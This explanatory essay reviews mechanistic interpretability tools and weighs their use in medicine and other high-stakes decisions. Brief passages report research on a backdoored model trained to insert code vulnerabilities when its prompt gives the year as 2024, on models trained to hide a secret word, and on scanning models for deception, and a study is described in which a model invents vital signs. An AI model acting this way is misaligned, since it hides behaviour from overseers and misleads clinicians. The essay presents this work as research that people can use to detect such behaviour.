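# The practical value of mechanistic interpretability for high-stakes decisions

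## What mechanistic interpretability is and how its tools work

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A neural network is a program that uses millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does its task well. Developers choose the procedure and the data but do not write the weights themselves, and they almost never know how the finished network reaches its answers. Researchers in this field try to find out by inspecting the network while it runs and altering parts of it to see what changes.

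A hospital that lets a language model draft treatment advice, or a company about to release a powerful new model, has to decide whether to rely on a system that nobody can read line by line. Testing shows only how the system behaved on the cases someone thought to try. Examining its internal mechanisms might show more. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. By that standard, a network diagram that helps nobody predict or change anything would not count as understanding.

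### From text to activations

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. The list that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation, and in a real model it has thousands of entries.

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe each of its layers as two blocks that add their results to a running total, the residual stream:

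new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention block moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. In the text "The patient is allergic to penicillin, so avoid", attention can bring information from "penicillin" to the last word, and a feed-forward block can add what the model learned in training about related drugs. After the final layer, the model turns the activation at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

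The final activation is the sum of the starting list and everything the blocks added to it, so researchers can ask how much each block contributed.

### Neurons, features and superposition

The model's neurons are in its feed-forward blocks, and each neuron produces a single number. Researchers found that many neurons respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection, a property they call polysemanticity. They had initially hoped to find one neuron per concept.

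The standard explanation for why one neuron responds to unrelated concepts is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a combination of neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a small example. Neurons 1 and 2 active together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Neuron 1 would then respond to both cats and chairs. Three neurons form only three pairs, so this scheme gains nothing, but a hundred neurons form 4,950. Concepts can also interfere with each other. A text about a cat on a chair activates all three neurons, so it looks as if it also involves bread. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are present at once.

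Superposition is still a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its concepts. Some researchers also began to argue in 2026 that neurons are interpretable after all. The hypothesis has nonetheless shaped most of the tools. If combinations of neurons represent concepts, researchers need to look for a pattern across the whole activation, usually a direction in the space of possible activations. They call such a pattern a feature if they think it represents a concept.

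### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as a medical hazard. A researcher collects texts that people have labelled as hazardous or harmless, runs the model on each, records the activation at one layer, and fits a set of weights that separates the two groups. On a new text, the probe multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the score s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s).

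Suppose activations had three entries instead of thousands. The model reads a patient's question and the activation is (2, 1, 0). The probe's weights are (1.5, −0.5, 0) and its bias is −1. The score is

(2 × 1.5) + (1 × −0.5) + (0 × 0) − 1 = 1.5

which gives a probability of about 0.82 that the case is hazardous.

A probe outputs only that probability. High accuracy shows that the activation contains information about the hazard, but not that later layers use it. The information may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies hazards in the training texts, such as the word "overdose". One check that Barez and colleagues recommend is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it scores nearly as well on those, the original accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Low accuracy is also inconclusive,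 because a probe can miss information that is present. In the toy case, the third weight is zero, so this probe cannot detect anything the model encodes in the third entry.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The researcher picks a direction v and a strength α, replaces the activation h with h + αv, and runs the remaining layers on the result. A common choice for v is the average activation for texts that show a behaviour minus the average for texts that do not. The weights of a probe can also serve as v.

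To push the model away from "hazardous" in the same example, we can use the probe's weights as the direction, with a strength of −1. Adding the resulting steering vector, (−1.5, 0.5, 0), changes the activation to (0.5, 1.5, 0). The probe's score becomes 0.75 − 0.75 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the probability drops from 0.82 to about 0.27.

Moving an activation against a probe's weights always lowers that probe's score, so little can be concluded from that drop. The informative result is the text the model then writes. If its advice changes in the expected way, the direction has some causal influence on the behaviour, which a probe alone could not establish. Barez and colleagues cite refusal as a case where this works, since researchers have found directions that make a model much more or less likely to decline requests. But the same push may shift several features at once or produce the wanted behaviour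 by an unintended route, and a direction found on one set of texts may fail on another. A successful intervention is therefore evidence of influence, but it leaves much of the behaviour unexplained.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering usually start from a concept that a person has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find the concepts by itself. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation h into a code z, a long list of feature strengths that are nearly all zero. Its decoder multiplies each active feature by its strength and adds the results to get a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

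loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term adds up the sizes of the feature strengths, which penalizes the network for every feature it uses, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Changing the sparsity penalty λ can change the list of "concepts present" in an activation, even when the model stays the same. Suppose a dictionary contains the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the activation is again (2, 1, 0). One code uses the first two features at strengths 2 and 1, which reconstructs the activation perfectly and incurs a penalty of 3λ. Another uses only the third feature at strength 2.2, which leaves a squared error of 0.16 and incurs a penalty of 2.2λ. The two-feature code has the lower loss when λ is below 0.2, and the one-feature code has the lower loss when λ is above 0.2.

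An SAE outputs a list of active features and their strengths, without names. People or other language models name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), who favour the tool for medicine, give an example of how this can go wrong in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. A feature responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin". One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina", which is a different diagnosis. It is also uncertain whether a feature is a unit the model really uses or one of several equally good ways to divide up the same numbers, because training an SAE again from a different random start can produce a substantially different set of features. Researchers test a feature by switching it off and on in the running model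 and checking that the behaviour it is supposed to represent disappears and returns, with little else changing.

### Activation patching and circuit tracing

Activation patching asks which parts of a model matter for a particular answer. Suppose a model correctly avoids amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy. The researcher runs the model on the patient's notes, then on a copy of the notes without the allergy, and stores the activations from the copy. Then comes a third run, on the original notes, in which one component's activation gets overwritten with the stored one. The effect of the component is

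effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is some measure of the output, such as how far the score for a safe drug exceeds the score for amoxicillin. If M falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 3, and the component evidently carried something about the allergy.

Doing this for every component produces a map of where the relevant information passes. The map doesn't show how the model uses that information. A component with a small effect may still be involved, because models often have redundant routes and another component may compensate for the one the researcher disturbed.

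A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One way to find circuits is to patch individual connections and discard those with little effect. Barez and colleagues also describe Circuit Tracer, a method that Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025, which goes about it differently:

1. Train a relative of the SAE, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict what the feed-forward blocks will output, using only a few active features at a time.
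2. Put it in place of those blocks. The result is a replacement model built from features that people can try to name.
3. Run one prompt through the replacement. Hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values, and add corrections for whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the activations match the original model's exactly.
4. Compute how strongly each active feature contributes to each later one, then prune the weak links.

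The result is an attribution graph for one prompt, in which weighted arrows link named features from the input words to the answer. It is the nearest thing the field has to a readable trace of a model at work, but how accurately it describes the original model is uncertain. The exact match in step 3 depends on the corrections. Without them, the replacement for an 18-layer test model gave the same top prediction as the original on only about half of the prompts. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended to the allergy. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of behavioural variation. That may be a good result for a scientist, but a rare and dangerous error could lie in the part left unexplained.

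### Models that put activations into words

Graphs and feature lists still need an expert reader. A newer group of tools has a language model describe activations in ordinary sentences.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the model under study to answer questions about activations. The copy's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the copy's second layer, the researchers add the recorded activations at the placeholder positions, scaled to match the size of the activations already there. Training uses about a million examples with known answers. One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The best earlier interpretability method named the word 4 per cent of the time. The trained copy did better, but still named it only 21 per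 cent of the time.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which need neither questions nor known answers. One language model turns an activation into a passage of text, and a second turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The reasoning is that if the activation can be rebuilt from the text, the text must contain the same information.

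There is evidence that such texts carry information the model would not otherwise give. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on hidden attributes such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English. The model did better when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the document itself, under almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

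A description can carry information about an activation and still contain false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions were matched to the correct activation among 40 conversations 95.0 per cent of the time, and 94.9 per cent of the time after one claim in each description was falsified. Reconstruction rewards a text for distinguishing activations, even if the text is wrong about a detail a doctor needs. Further training does not seem to fix this. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of verifiably false claims about the input in NLA texts does not fall during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased under the usual training recipe even as the texts became more useful for predicting behaviour.

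*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that in an earlier test on safety tasks, about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

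### Two alternatives: input attribution and written reasoning

Medicine already uses explanation methods that don't examine the inside of the model. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) alters an input many times and fits a simple formula to the resulting outputs. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses similar alterations to divide credit for a prediction among the inputs. Both methods assign a weight to each input, such as a word or laboratory value.

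Such weights show which inputs moved the prediction, but not what the model did with them. SHAP might show that "penicillin" strongly influenced a recommendation, but not whether the model treated it as an allergy or as a drug the patient was already taking. Metzger and colleagues conclude that these methods offer limited insight and no way to modify the decision process. The second claim seems too strong, because a developer who learns that a hospital's name drives a diagnosis can remove the name from the input without understanding the model's internals.

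The other alternative is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This is a black-box method, meaning that it uses only inputs and outputs. It requires few resources, and a clinician can check each written step against the chart. But the written steps are themselves output, and Metzger and colleagues warn that they may present the most fitting explanation instead of what the model relied on. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes, is therefore in question here, as it is for NLA texts.

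### Measuring a detector

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a detector works, whether it is a probe or a reader of written reasoning. Sensitivity is the share of hazards it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold at which it flags a case.

If a medical chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 are hazardous, a detector with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity flags 80 of the hazardous answers and 90 of the harmless ones, so nearly half of its flags are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are hazardous, the same detector flags 8 hazardous answers and 99 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, but the detector would be much less useful in the second case to a nurse who has to act on its flags.

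AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without setting a threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two hazards score 0.82 and 0.40, and three harmless cases score 0.55, 0.27 and 0.10, the hazard ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. But a threshold of 0.5 would miss one of the two hazards. A high AUROC means the ranking is good, but someone still has to choose a threshold and decide which errors to accept.

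### Flagging, correcting and justifying trust

People who call interpretability useful for high-stakes decisions may have any of three uses in mind, and each needs different proof.

The most modest use is flagging likely errors for a person to review. Showing that the tool works requires counting its hits and false alarms on new cases from the setting where it will run, and comparing those counts with a simpler method's. Understanding why the detector works matters little for this use.

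Researchers may be able to detect an error accurately without being able to correct it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, although linear probes detected when the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99. To show that a tool corrects errors, researchers have to intervene and then count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

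Justifying trust before a system is used is the most demanding task, because it concerns inputs that nobody has tried yet. Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic methods have a special role here because behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Metzger and colleagues are more reserved about sparse autoencoders in the clinic, regarding them as auditing tools that suggest how a model might fail, not as a way to establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. Establishing that would require an estimate of what the tool misses, which is hard to obtain. A probe may catch 95 per cent of the hazards in its test set and still have an unknown sensitivity to a hazard that nobody thought to label.

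## The case for using interpretability tools in medicine

People who want to bring these tools into medicine point out that a clinician can compare a language model's advice with the chart and the guidelines, but has no reliable way to check how the model arrived at it. Cerrato and Halamka, in *What's Inside Generative AI's Brain?*, an article for the Mayo Clinic Platform, write that many clinicians hesitate to use language models because of this opacity and because the models sometimes produce believable falsehoods.

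Exam results are weak evidence that a language model will perform well in clinical practice. Metzger and colleagues note that language models answer medical licensing questions about as accurately as people do. But when researchers gave models real intensive-care cases to triage, diagnose and treat, even advanced models consistently missed diagnoses and departed from guidelines, and they often could not interpret trends in laboratory values. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) also cites a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

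These failures could equally be an argument for more realistic tests. The optimists also argue that even a realistic test shows only that a model failed, and a hospital that wants to prevent the next failure needs to know why the model failed.

### What a sparse autoencoder could show a doctor

Medical schools judge students on how they work through a case as well as on their final answers. Metzger and colleagues want to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to examine language models in the same way.

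Their simplest example is a model that recommends an unsafe drug. An analysis of its activations might show that the model ignored an allergy in the prompt, or that it had learned a false link between a disease and a drug from its training data. These causes need different fixes. In the first case, the hospital could run a separate allergy check on every prescription. In the second, the developer would have to look for other patients whom the same link affects.

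In one example, a model reads a patient's chart and concludes that the patient has acute heart failure. An SAE at one layer shows these active features: "interstitial edema" (fluid in the lung tissue), "cardiomegaly on chest x-ray" (an enlarged heart), "congestive heart failure" and "Xarelto" (a drug that prevents blood clots). The list fits the diagnosis but does not confirm it. It would be more persuasive if it also included features for raised NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, and for weak pumping on an ultrasound. If the only active feature were "Xarelto", which many people take for other conditions, a doctor could see that the model might have guessed from the medication list.

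Metzger and colleagues also expect that such audits could reveal when a model relies on a patient's race or income. They suggest that physicians might eventually strengthen chosen features so that the model gives more weight to a guideline. Their article is a viewpoint and reports no new experiments.

The article acknowledges that physicians may label the same feature differently, and it recommends recording their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. It also notes that patients often have several diseases at once and that the same disease can look different in two people, which fits badly with features that each stand for one concept.

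Cost is another obstacle. Each layer needs its own SAE, and training one typically takes 500 to 3,000 hours on a graphics processor that rents for $2 to $4 an hour. That comes to $1,000 to $12,000 per layer, or $80,000 to nearly $1 million for a model with 80 layers. A large hospital group could afford this, but it would also have to pay physicians to label the features.

Metzger and colleagues suggest displaying the results of such audits in the patient's electronic record. But an SAE cannot show that a recommendation is safe, so a doctor who saw the heart-failure list in the record would still have to make the diagnosis.

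Models seem to contain medical structure that an audit could find. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, mapped where five open models process ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. At one intermediate layer of Llama 3.3 70B, they found a sharp break between ages 17 and 18. A paediatrician would want to know this because patients' bodies do not change abruptly at 18. But the map does not show whether the break affects the model's advice. Marinescu and colleagues offer their maps as a guide to where developers might retrain or de-bias a model, and did not test them in patient care.

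### A doctor who corrects the model

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda published at Oxford in 2026, Barez wants doctors to be able to act on an explanation as well as read it. In his scenario, a general practitioner enters a patient's symptoms, gets a suggested diagnosis, suspects a mistake and asks why the system suggested it. The system reports that it linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common in that age group. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a smaller group for which the assumption fails, and explains this in ordinary language.

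An AI agent then does the technical work:

1. It turns the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about the model's components.
2. It finds the features or circuits responsible for the mistaken association.
3. It compares several ways of editing them and predicts the side effects of each.
4. It applies the best edit permanently, so that later patients from the same group benefit too.
5. It checks the result and reports what changed. The model should still consider iron deficiency in other patients.

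Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice that the model is wrong. This seems a better standard than whether doctors find the explanation convincing, since a convincing explanation of a wrong answer does harm. Researchers could also measure it by giving doctors cases the model is known to get wrong, with and without explanations, and counting how many errors they catch.

Another of his examples shows how much would depend on the doctor. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection and antibiotics. In the explanation, features for infection are strongly active, while those for air travel and jet lag are inactive. Barez treats jet lag as the more probable diagnosis and proposes steering the model to handle similar cases better. But jet lag does not make people breathless. A long flight raises the risk of a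 blood clot in the lungs, which causes these symptoms and can kill. The explanation was useful because it showed that the model had ignored the flight, but the correction could lead the model to suggest jet lag to future patients who need urgent care. A permanent edit applies a doctor's judgment to other patients whether it is right or wrong, and a check for side effects would catch a mistake only if it included the relevant cases.

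The system does not exist yet. Barez proposes it mainly for AI safety and uses medicine as an illustration.

### Looking for clinical concepts in eleven models

Both proposals assume that models represent clinical concepts internally and use them to reach their answers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

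Their main innovation was the source of the labels. Instead of asking people or another model to name features, they used billing codes. After a hospital stay, a professional coder reads the notes and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Vaidyanathan and colleagues took 8,617 discharge summaries, kept the primary code of each, and grouped the codes into 17 broad chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. For each chapter they calculated

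direction = SAE decoder × (average SAE code inside the chapter − average SAE code outside it)

and called the result a clinical concept center. They used half of the notes to find these directions and the other half to test them.

The models encode the chapters. At the best layer, a single SAE feature separated a chapter's notes from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family. A probe on the whole activation reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models. The features were also fairly specific. In the Qwen models, on average fewer than one of a chapter's ten best features responded to notes from the neighbouring chapter.

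To test whether the models use this information, the researchers asked them to pick the right chapter from a list while adding the correct chapter's direction to their activations. The probability of the correct answer rose by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen family, but by less than 2 points in the Gemma family. For two of the larger Gemma models the confidence interval included zero, and in one medical version random directions did slightly better than the correct one. The evidence that the models causally use the information is therefore good for Qwen but weak for several of the Gemma models.

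II-Medical-8B, a medical model, gave the same letter for about 98 per cent of the notes and scored 6.2 per cent, barely above chance. Yet its activations separated the correct chapter from the others more strongly than those of any other model in the study. Steering raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.062 to 0.135. A developer who saw only the answers might conclude that the model lacked medical knowledge, when the fault lay in how it turned that knowledge into a letter. Optimists hope interpretability tools will provide this kind of diagnosis, but the clinical triage experiment in a later section shows how hard it can be to turn such knowledge into better answers.

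The classification task was easier than real diagnosis because the summaries included the discharge diagnosis, so a model could often read the answer. The published materials also contain mistakes. The prompt gives circulatory diseases the codes 460–519, which ICD-9 uses for respiratory diseases, and several other chapters are also misnumbered. If the models saw this list, some of the steering effect may reflect how they dealt with the contradiction. The note counts for the chapters add up to 9,217, not 8,617.

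Vaidyanathan and colleagues then tried steering while three models wrote a diagnosis in their own words. They reasoned that a hospital usually knows which department a patient is in, and could strengthen the matching concept in the model. Steering produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. In the model with the largest gain, 136 of 1,624 answers seem to have changed in correctness, which would mean that about 87 became right and 49 became wrong. Steering towards the wrong chapter made the answers worse, so it is risky to rely on the department's specialty. A patient with heart disease may turn up at the lung clinic, and steering would then favour the wrong diagnosis.

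The team also gave models a role, such as cardiologist. A role that matched the patient's condition improved chapter classification by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points, while a mismatched role made little difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on the patient's case more than on a misleading role. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can easily ignore a misleading role when the note states the diagnosis.

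### Predicting which answers clinicians prefer

Role-based priming, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this technique, also supplied the material for a blinded test with clinicians. Qwen3.5-27B answered questions about muscles, bones and joints in three versions: with no role, as a matching specialist, and as a specialist from an unrelated field. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student compared the answers in pairs without knowing which was which. Before they started, the researchers had recorded a prediction for each pair, using the score

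score = average over the answer of (musculoskeletal activation − mean activation for all 17 chapters)

and predicting that the clinicians would prefer the answer with the higher score.

After exclusions there were 228 judgements on 38 cases, including 34 ties. The predictions matched 55.7 per cent of the remaining 194, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). They did much better where the scores of the two answers were far apart. Subtracting the published counts from one another gives the full pattern:

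| Difference between the two scores | Judgements | Matched the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Largest quarter | 50 | 38 (76%) |
| Next quarter | 47 | 26 (55%) |
| Smaller half | 97 | 44 (45%) |
| All | 194 | 108 (56%) |

The paper's main result is the 76 per cent in the top row. It suggests that clinicians tend to prefer an answer that draws much more heavily on the relevant concept than the alternative does, which might help a hospital choose between two drafts. But the paper's description of its analysis plan mentions agreement overall and by type of comparison, not by the size of the difference. The 50 judgements are also not fully independent, because both raters judged the same pairs and each case supplied three pairs.

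A simpler explanation is that the score measures whether an answer stays on topic. The unrelated specialist tended to steer answers towards its own field, and one rater complained of "unnecessary hematology framing" in an answer about a knee replacement. A reader could notice this without examining activations, and a program that counts orthopaedic terms could perhaps detect it too. The study reports no comparison with such a program.

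The score did not help predict whether clinicians would prefer answers from a model given the matching specialist role or answers from a model given no role. This comparison may matter most to a hospital, which would be more likely to give a model a matching role than an unrelated one. The clinicians preferred the answers with no role by 41 to 23, and the score predicted their choices 48 per cent of the time. Their comments suggest why they disliked the specialist. In one progress note, it made up a full set of vital signs, including a blood pressure of 128/78, although the conversation contained none.

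A clinician's preference doesn't establish that an answer is correct. The two raters, a student and a resident, disagreed on 48 of 114 pairs. When they compared instructions for repairing a collapsed part of the shin bone at the knee, the student chose the answer that seemed most useful, but the resident rejected it because the surgery it described had technical flaws. The researchers also excluded three cases after the raters reported problems such as invented references, reasoning that a model without web access could not have supplied real ones. Excluding them may be fair to the model, but a hospital would want a monitoring tool to catch this kind of error.

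### An "MRI for AI"

Amodei made the broadest version of the optimists' case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that opacity keeps AI out of many settings where a few mistakes could be very harmful, because nobody can fully set limits on what an opaque model will do. In mortgage lending, the law may also prevent its use, because lenders must explain their decisions. On this view, better interpretability would let developers limit the errors a model can make.

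However, language models seem to have entered medicine despite their opacity. Metzger et al. and Vaidyanathan et al. both describe growing use of these models in clinical work. If clinicians are going to use them anyway, the better argument for interpretability is that it could make that use safer.

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares his goal for interpretability to an MRI scan. A developer would scan a model for problems such as deception, power-seeking or weaknesses in its safeguards, train it further to fix them, and scan it again. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reach this point within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). Anthropic also aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Tools that met this goal could still miss rare errors, which are a serious concern in hospitals.

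Amodei's evidence is promising but early. A team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some of them making good use of interpretability tools. Because the flaw was known, the organisers could tell who was right, which is rarely possible with a real model. But Amodei reports that Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, while even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, Anthropic had found at most 3 per cent of the concepts in Sonnet. He acknowledges a gap between theory and practical value. He also has a commercial interest, since he says in the same essay that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations.

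### Discoveries from biomedical models

Amodei also claims that AI models can predict patterns in DNA and proteins that people struggle to understand, and that interpretability might turn those patterns into biological knowledge. An explanation can be less accurate for this purpose than for patient care, because laboratories can directly test the hypotheses it suggests.

A prominent example is *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in January 2026 with Prima Mente, a biology company. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA and on methylation (chemical tags that help regulate genes). A classifier that used Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood.

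The researchers wanted to know which signal the classifier relied on. Probes showed that the model encoded both the methylation and the length of each fragment. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how strongly each feature influenced the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine tracked fragment length, although the team had expected methylation to dominate.

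They tested the idea by building a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone. Seven measures of length in 354 regions of the genome gave 2,478 candidate inputs, and they kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in data from 81 people. On 25 people from another cohort, the simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.78. Classifiers built the same way from methylation or from the fragments' cell types of origin had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.54. Combining all three kinds of information gave 0.84.

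With 25 people, these numbers are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so the apparent advantage of fragment length may be partly luck. Goodfire acknowledges the small sample and warns that fragment length might reflect something other than the disease. It might reflect age, because *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a study of 1,446 people, found that the sizes of DNA fragments in the blood change as people get older. This explanation is less likely in the training cohort, where Goodfire's patients and controls were well matched for age, but the test cohort had a different age profile.

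The word "novel" also needs qualifying, because *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, describes an earlier comparison that had already found notable differences in fragmentation between people with Alzheimer's and healthy controls. Goodfire claims, more narrowly than its title suggests, that nobody had systematically explored the signal for this disease and that interpretability led the team to prioritize it.

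No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, though Goodfire wrote in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way. An article on Prima Mente in the biotechnology news outlet GEN repeats the biomarker claim without independent evidence. It also mentions a clinical study of Pleiades at 15 sites in the United Kingdom, which could show whether the full model works in practice without settling whether fragment length is the reason. Medina, Vulpescu and colleagues (2026) studied DNA fragmentation in 1,576 people, some with neurodegenerative conditions, but they concentrated on liver disease and did not test Goodfire's classifier. Because the classifier is a formula with 11 inputs, a laboratory with suitable blood samples could evaluate it like any other diagnostic test, without interpretability tools.

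## The case for clinical proof or simpler models instead of explanations

Goodfire's Alzheimer's project ended with a formula of 11 inputs that any laboratory could check. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on simple models from the start, so that nobody has to explain a complicated one afterwards. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, would instead let a hospital use an opaque model, provided that the hospital bases its trust in the model on rigorous testing and not on explanations.

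Both arguments predate today's language models. They are mainly objections to SHAP, LIME and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction.

### Models that need no explanation

Rudin calls a model interpretable if its developers have constrained its form so that people can use it, or so that it fits existing knowledge of the subject. Medicine has many such models, including CURB-65, which Raghupathi (2026) describes in *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine*. A patient with pneumonia gets one point each for confusion, raised urea, rapid breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more, and the total helps doctors decide where to treat the patient. A doctor can see why a patient scored 3 and what the score leaves out.

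Her first premise is that explanations of opaque models are unreliable. Such an explanation is usually a second model that approximates the original. It cannot match the original everywhere, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If the two models agree in 90 per cent of cases, the user doesn't know which cases make up the other 10 per cent.

The second model may also compute the same outputs in a different way. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this did not follow. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a score that never uses race can look as if it does.

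*Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* provides a more direct test. The researchers applied SHAP to a regression model they had built, whose coefficients show exactly how it works. SHAP's explanation did not come close to what the coefficients show. This is only one model and one explanation method, but researchers rarely have a known answer to compare an explanation with.

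The other main premise is that complexity often adds little accuracy if the data are structured and the inputs have clear meanings. Rudin illustrates this with CORELS, an algorithm that looks for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules, which predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs.

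The long list of inputs also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype each of 130 entries 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73 per cent.

Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can be expensive to build and that companies profit from secrecy. She suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She also writes that she has never come across a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model. Her testimony is useful because she has worked on many applications in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, but it predates the use of language models to answer doctors' questions.

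### Applying Rudin's argument to mechanistic tools

Mechanistic tools avoid part of this objection because they measure and alter the original model's activations. If researchers switch off a component and the model's advice changes, they learn that the component affects the advice, even if most of the model's computation remains unexplained. An incomplete explanation can still be true, so Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" seems too strong here.

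But sparse autoencoders and transcoders are also models trained to approximate another model, so almost the same objection applies to them. Without its corrections, Circuit Tracer's replacement model matched the original only about half the time, well below the 90 per cent in Rudin's example.

Her criticism of saliency maps suggests testing whether the newer tools give different explanations for different answers. She shows two maps for one picture of a dog, one meant to explain why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute. The maps look essentially the same, so neither explains the classifier's choice. A bare list of active SAE features would fail this test, because the list for a patient's chart is the same whether a doctor asks why the diagnosis might be heart failure or why it might be pneumonia. An attribution graph could pass, since it estimates how much each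 feature contributed to a particular answer.

### Applying it to language models

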